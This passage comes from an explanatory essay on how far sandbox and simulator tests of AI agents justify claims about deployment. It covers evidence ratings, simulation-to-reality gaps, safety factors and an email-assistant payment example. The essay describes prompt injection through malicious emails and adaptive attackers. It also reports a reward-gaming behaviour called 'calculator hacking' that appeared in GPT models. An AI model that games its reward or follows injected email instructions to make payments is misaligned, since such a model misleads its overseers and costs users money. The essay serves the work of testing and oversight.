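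The tested property, P, is also separate from the deployment claim, D. P might be that the assistant made no unauthorised payment in 1,000 listed test cases, and D that it will rarely make one for customers. Six groups of assumptions, which Singh and colleagues call filters, connect the two:

- *Fidelity*: the environment reproduces the features of the real system that matter to the claim, such as how the bank handles a repeated request.
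- *Coverage*: the cases that testers ran include the situations and attackers that the claim is about. Cases that the apparatus could have run don't count.
- *Observability*: the monitors record what reviewers need to recognise a failure. An agent's own report that it paid the right person is not enough.
- *Containment*: the boundary limits the harm a run can do, which it failed to do in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.
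- *Transfer*: there is a reason to expect the result to hold outside the test, such as a comparison of simulated and real outcomes.
- *Governance*: someone with the authority to do so reviews the records, and it is clear how they affect the decision to deploy.

Repeatability is not on this list of filters, and Singh and colleagues treat it separately from transfer. A simulator may give the same wrong answer every time.

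### The weakest necessary evidence

Singh and colleagues rate the evidence on 15 more detailed dimensions, including containment, timing and the realism of attacks. Each dimension gets one of four ratings for a particular claim. "Strong" requires documented measurements and records that a reviewer can inspect. "Moderate" means that the evidence is plausible but not fully validated, and "Weak" means that it is partial or barely relevant to the main threat. "Absent" means that the necessary evidence doesn't exist. If reviewers can't tell, they mark the dimension "Unclear", which counts as Absent when they judge the claim.

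Let Rel(D) be the set of dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for D, and let e(d) be the rating of dimension d. The highest rating the claim can have is

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

If one necessary dimension is Weak and the rest are Strong, the claim is at most Weak. This limit, L(D), rises only when every dimension with the lowest rating improves. It limits what a reader may conclude and is not a probability that the agent is safe. Even if every rating is Strong, the claim isn't proven, because problems can arise from the way the parts interact.

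In one of the four worked examples in *AI Sandboxes*, an agent completes most of its tasks in WebArena, a set of web applications that researchers host themselves, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools in which the effects of earlier actions persist. Someone then concludes that the agent can safely use real accounts.

| Necessary evidence | Rating |
|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | Strong |
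| Ability to repeat the test | Strong |
| Resistance to injected instructions | Weak |
| Consequences of actions that nobody can undo | Weak |
| Limits on what the agent can do with real accounts | Absent |

The claim is therefore rated Absent. The test doesn't justify calling the agent safe, because nobody has shown that the permission system would hold with real accounts. Running more tasks in the same sandbox wouldn't show this. The rating doesn't mean that the agent is dangerous, and the test does support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox. Singh and colleagues didn't run this test. The ratings describe a hypothetical set of runs that keeps full records and omits prompt injection, so they don't assess WebArena or ToolSandbox.

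A designer can also change which evidence is needed. A fixed check, such as the payment list, may remove the need for evidence about the model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues allow this only if the check is independent of the model and separate evidence shows that the check works. A list compiled by a language model from incoming emails would not be independent.

### Two parts of the gap between simulation and reality

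Fidelity and transfer both concern the difference between the test and the real system. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, divides this difference into two parts. The paper covers software that learns to defend computer networks by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. The software learns in a simulator because its mistakes would disrupt a real network.

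The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between a real network, including its users and attackers, and its imitation. A program trained against one predictable attacker may learn a defence that fails when the attacker behaves differently. If the simulator has no ordinary users, the program may learn to stop attacks by blocking everybody.

The *modelling gap* comes from how designers turn the work into a task for the program: what it observes, what it can do, how time passes and how they score it. Workshop participants complained of "magic" observations, such as a signal that identifies which computers an attacker controls. A real defender has to infer this from alerts and logs. Many simulators also make attacker and defender take turns, although on a real network both can act at any time. Copying the network exactly would not fix either problem.

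The email assistant has both gaps. Any difference between the imitation bank and the real one is part of the virtualisation gap. If the test labels each email as coming from inside or outside the company, and the real mail server doesn't, that is a modelling gap. The consequences differ somewhat from those for network defenders, because a program trained in a flawed simulator can learn to rely on the flaw. An assistant that is only tested there doesn't learn from it, but its test results may still be wrong.

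*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) shows how much of the virtualisation gap can remain in a commercial test. The test used simulated conversations to screen customer-service agents before release. A batch of 100 took less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But the tools that change data were imitations that returned invented replies in the right format, so the tests did not examine the real systems' delays, stored data or side effects. If an agent makes payments, faults in those areas can lose money.

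Whether a simulated result is right can depend on which moment the claim is about, so the choice of when to score the result can matter as much as how well the simulator imitates the real system. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents and fixed programs control real smart-home devices and compared the outcomes with those in a simulator. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera caught 42 failures that each lasted less than a second. In five pilot trials, the program sent the command to turn a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The light was still on every time, but a check after it had settled found nothing wrong.

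Zhan and colleagues define the *false clearance risk* as the probability that the real system fails, given that the simulator passed it. They count a trial only if a camera or other instrument has first been shown to distinguish success from failure, so that missing evidence isn't counted as agreement. They also tried a second simulator, which never disagreed with the first on any case both covered, but only the camera showed what both had missed. Agreement between simulators can therefore be as misleading as agreement between Yang's judges.

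### Multiplying by a safety factor

Instead of rating the evidence, a tester can keep the simulated failure rate and add a margin for error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest multiplying the simulated rate p by a safety factor n:

estimated rate in deployment = p × n.

If the email assistant makes a wrong payment in 0.5% of simulated requests and the factor is 10, the estimate for deployment is 5%, and the company should plan for 500 wrong payments in 10,000 requests instead of 50. Reid and colleagues recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting. They don't say how to convert a level of confidence into a number, so the 10 in this example is a guess.

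Calibrating the factor requires pairs of simulated and real rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, collected such pairs at OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the next model write a new reply at a randomly chosen point. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those in real use after the model was released. Most simulated rates were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

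The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off. It was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward that the company had first found in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A safety factor of 10 would have raised the prediction to 17, less than half the real rate.

Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real software, including imitated tools. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Other errors came from changes in what users asked, and the two kinds of error sometimes cancelled out. Correcting only one kind could therefore make a forecast worse, and a factor calibrated before the correction would no longer apply. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each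 rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If an earlier version of the email assistant is already in use, its record may be as good a starting point as a simulation.

If the simulation recorded no failures, multiplying the observed failure rate p by a safety factor still gives zero, so the tester has to replace p with a nonzero value. With no failures in 600 independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5%, which a factor of 10 raises to 5%. Williams and colleagues instead estimate the rate from K failures in N cases as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which gives 0.083% here, or 0.83% after multiplication. The first result is six times the second because it starts from a cautious upper limit rather than an estimate.

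Neither the rule of three nor multiplying its limit by 10 helps if the simulator can't produce the failure at all. For 240 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.25% on the failure rate, and a factor of 10 raises it to 12.5%. In Zhan and colleagues' trials with lights, 42 failures in 240 trials would be a rate of 17.5%, which is above both limits. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberate stress tests.

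An adaptive attacker can make the failure rate in deployment much higher than in simulation. If one malicious email in 200 makes the assistant pay, the simulated rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who keeps sending that email always succeeds, so the factor multiplying the simulated rate would have to be 200. That factor would also change whenever someone found a better attack or the company blocked an old one, so past data can't determine its value. Reid and colleagues exclude adversarial settings from their guidance, and Williams and colleagues studied ordinary ChatGPT use.

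Tests made of attacks can also overstate the failure rate in deployment. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports defects in 4,179 of 10,000 turns (41.79%) in conversations full of deliberate traps, and warns that this is not the failure rate to expect in production. Multiplying that rate by 10 would give an impossible 418%.

### One claim about the email assistant

Consider the claim that the email assistant will make fewer than one unauthorised payment in 10,000 requests. An unauthorised payment here is one whose recipient or amount the user did not intend. Let a be the share of requests in which the assistant reads a malicious email, s the share of those that lead to an unauthorised payment, and e the rate of unauthorised payments from ordinary errors. The claim is that

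a s + (1 − a) e < 0.0001.

If 1% of requests involve a malicious email and ordinary errors never occur, the claim holds only if attacks succeed at most 1% of the time. If 10% of requests involve a malicious email, the limit on the attack success rate, s, falls to 0.1%. Testing the assistant alone cannot establish the claim, because the share of requests that involve a malicious email, a, depends on the attackers.

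Suppose the assistant has a check that allows a payment only if it goes to a listed account or the user has approved the exact recipient and amount. The developers want to support the claim by testing each part of the system.

| Assumption | Experiment | Result that would refute it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes the check | Try to pay a test account through every tool, browser session and scheduled job | One payment that arrives without an entry in the check's log | Routes that nobody listed or that a later update adds |
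| The check blocks payments the user did not intend | Send it labelled payments, including altered account numbers and inflated amounts | More harmful payments allowed than the claim permits | Kinds of fraud missing from the labelled set |
| Users refuse false requests for approval | Insert harmless false requests into the work of real users who have agreed to a trial | Users approve more of them than the claim permits | Their attention after months of routine approvals |
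| Attacks seldom make the model request a bad payment | Let attackers revise their emails against the complete assistant in a sandbox | A success rate clearly above the assumed one | Better attacks, and different behaviour outside the test |
| The model, the check and the user rarely fail together | Record all three responses to the same attacks | Many more joint failures than the estimate allows | Joint failures too rare to appear in the sample |
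| Malicious emails are as rare as assumed | Have people examine a random sample of real incoming mail | A share clearly above the assumed one | Attacks that the examiners missed, and later campaigns |
| The imitation bank behaves like the real one | Send small sums between test accounts and interrupt the connection | A repeated or altered payment that the imitation did not produce | Rare outages and behaviour under heavy load |
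| The records reveal every unauthorised payment | Plant known cases and compare the logs with bank statements | A planted case that the review misses | Cases that the user doesn't recognise either |
| Ordinary errors are rare enough | Run a random sample of real requests without attacks | An error rate clearly above the limit | Unusual requests and changes in what users ask |

Suppose the developers have tried every known route, tested the check on a large labelled set and run a fixed collection of injected emails with an imitation bank. They might rate the evidence for the first assumption Strong and for the second Moderate. The evidence about attacks on the model is Weak, since no attacker adapted to it. Nobody has yet examined real mail or used the real bank, so the evidence on both is Absent, and more sandbox runs wouldn't change that. The support for the whole claim is therefore Absent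 too.

The developers could remove the option of approving other accounts and make only the narrower claim that the assistant never pays an account the user hasn't listed. They would then need evidence that all payments go through the check, that only the user can change the list, and that the real bank pays the account named in the request. They would not need evidence about the model or the number of attacks.

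Or they could measure the original rate directly. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to a realistic sandbox, then to a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and finally to full deployment with monitoring. By the rule of three, the pilot would need about 30,000 independent requests without an unauthorised payment, which would take a month at 1,000 requests a day. A single unauthorised payment would raise the number to about 47,000. The result would apply to the attackers who wrote during the pilot, and criminals may ignore a service until it has many users. Reid and colleagues add that the closer human supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

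### Judgement, partial progress and the cost of realism

Critics could call the ratings subjective, because Singh and colleagues assigned them by judging published sources against written criteria. They avoid numerical scores because the evidence is rarely precise enough to support them. They reply that each rating comes with a stated claim, a criterion and a record, so another reviewer can challenge it. This lets others inspect the judgement but does not make it reliable. Two reviewers could rate the same evidence separately and publish their disagreements. The larger risk is in choosing which dimensions are necessary, because leaving out the weakest one raises the result. Singh and colleagues forbid removing a dimension just because its rating is inconvenient, but that rule works only if someone notices the omission.

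A minimum can also hide progress. If the email assistant's developers improve eight of the nine assumptions in the table from Weak to Strong, the claim remains Weak. Singh and colleagues therefore keep the full set of ratings beside the minimum to show what has improved and what to test next. Reviewers can also be too strict if they apply the rule mechanically. A pilot with 30,000 clean requests is direct evidence about the overall rate, even if nobody has measured how often the model and the check fail together. The necessary evidence depends on the argument. For an argument from the pilot, trustworthy records and representative requests matter more than a separate test of each part.

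Realistic tests have drawbacks too. A live bank and real users change from day to day, so nobody can repeat a test exactly, and a failure can lose someone's savings. Singh and colleagues respond that each stage of testing is suited to different questions and that none replaces the others. A tester can repeat one case a thousand times in a simulator, while a field trial exposes the system to conditions nobody thought to simulate. Hicks and colleagues advise starting with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its essential structure, then restoring realism step by step and checking the results against real or closely imitated systems.

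Testers can also replace a dangerous case with a harmless one that has the same mechanism. Zhan and colleagues studied lights instead of space heaters, because a heater that stays on too long is dangerous. For the email assistant, payments of a few cents between test accounts could serve the same purpose. From their trials, Zhan and colleagues also predicted which simulator passes would fail when a door sensor controlled a lamp, a combination they had not measured on real devices. In all 11 test sessions, these predictions were better than ones that ignored which property was being tested. The trials covered only smart-home devices and involved no attacker, so the approach still needs to be tested on payments.
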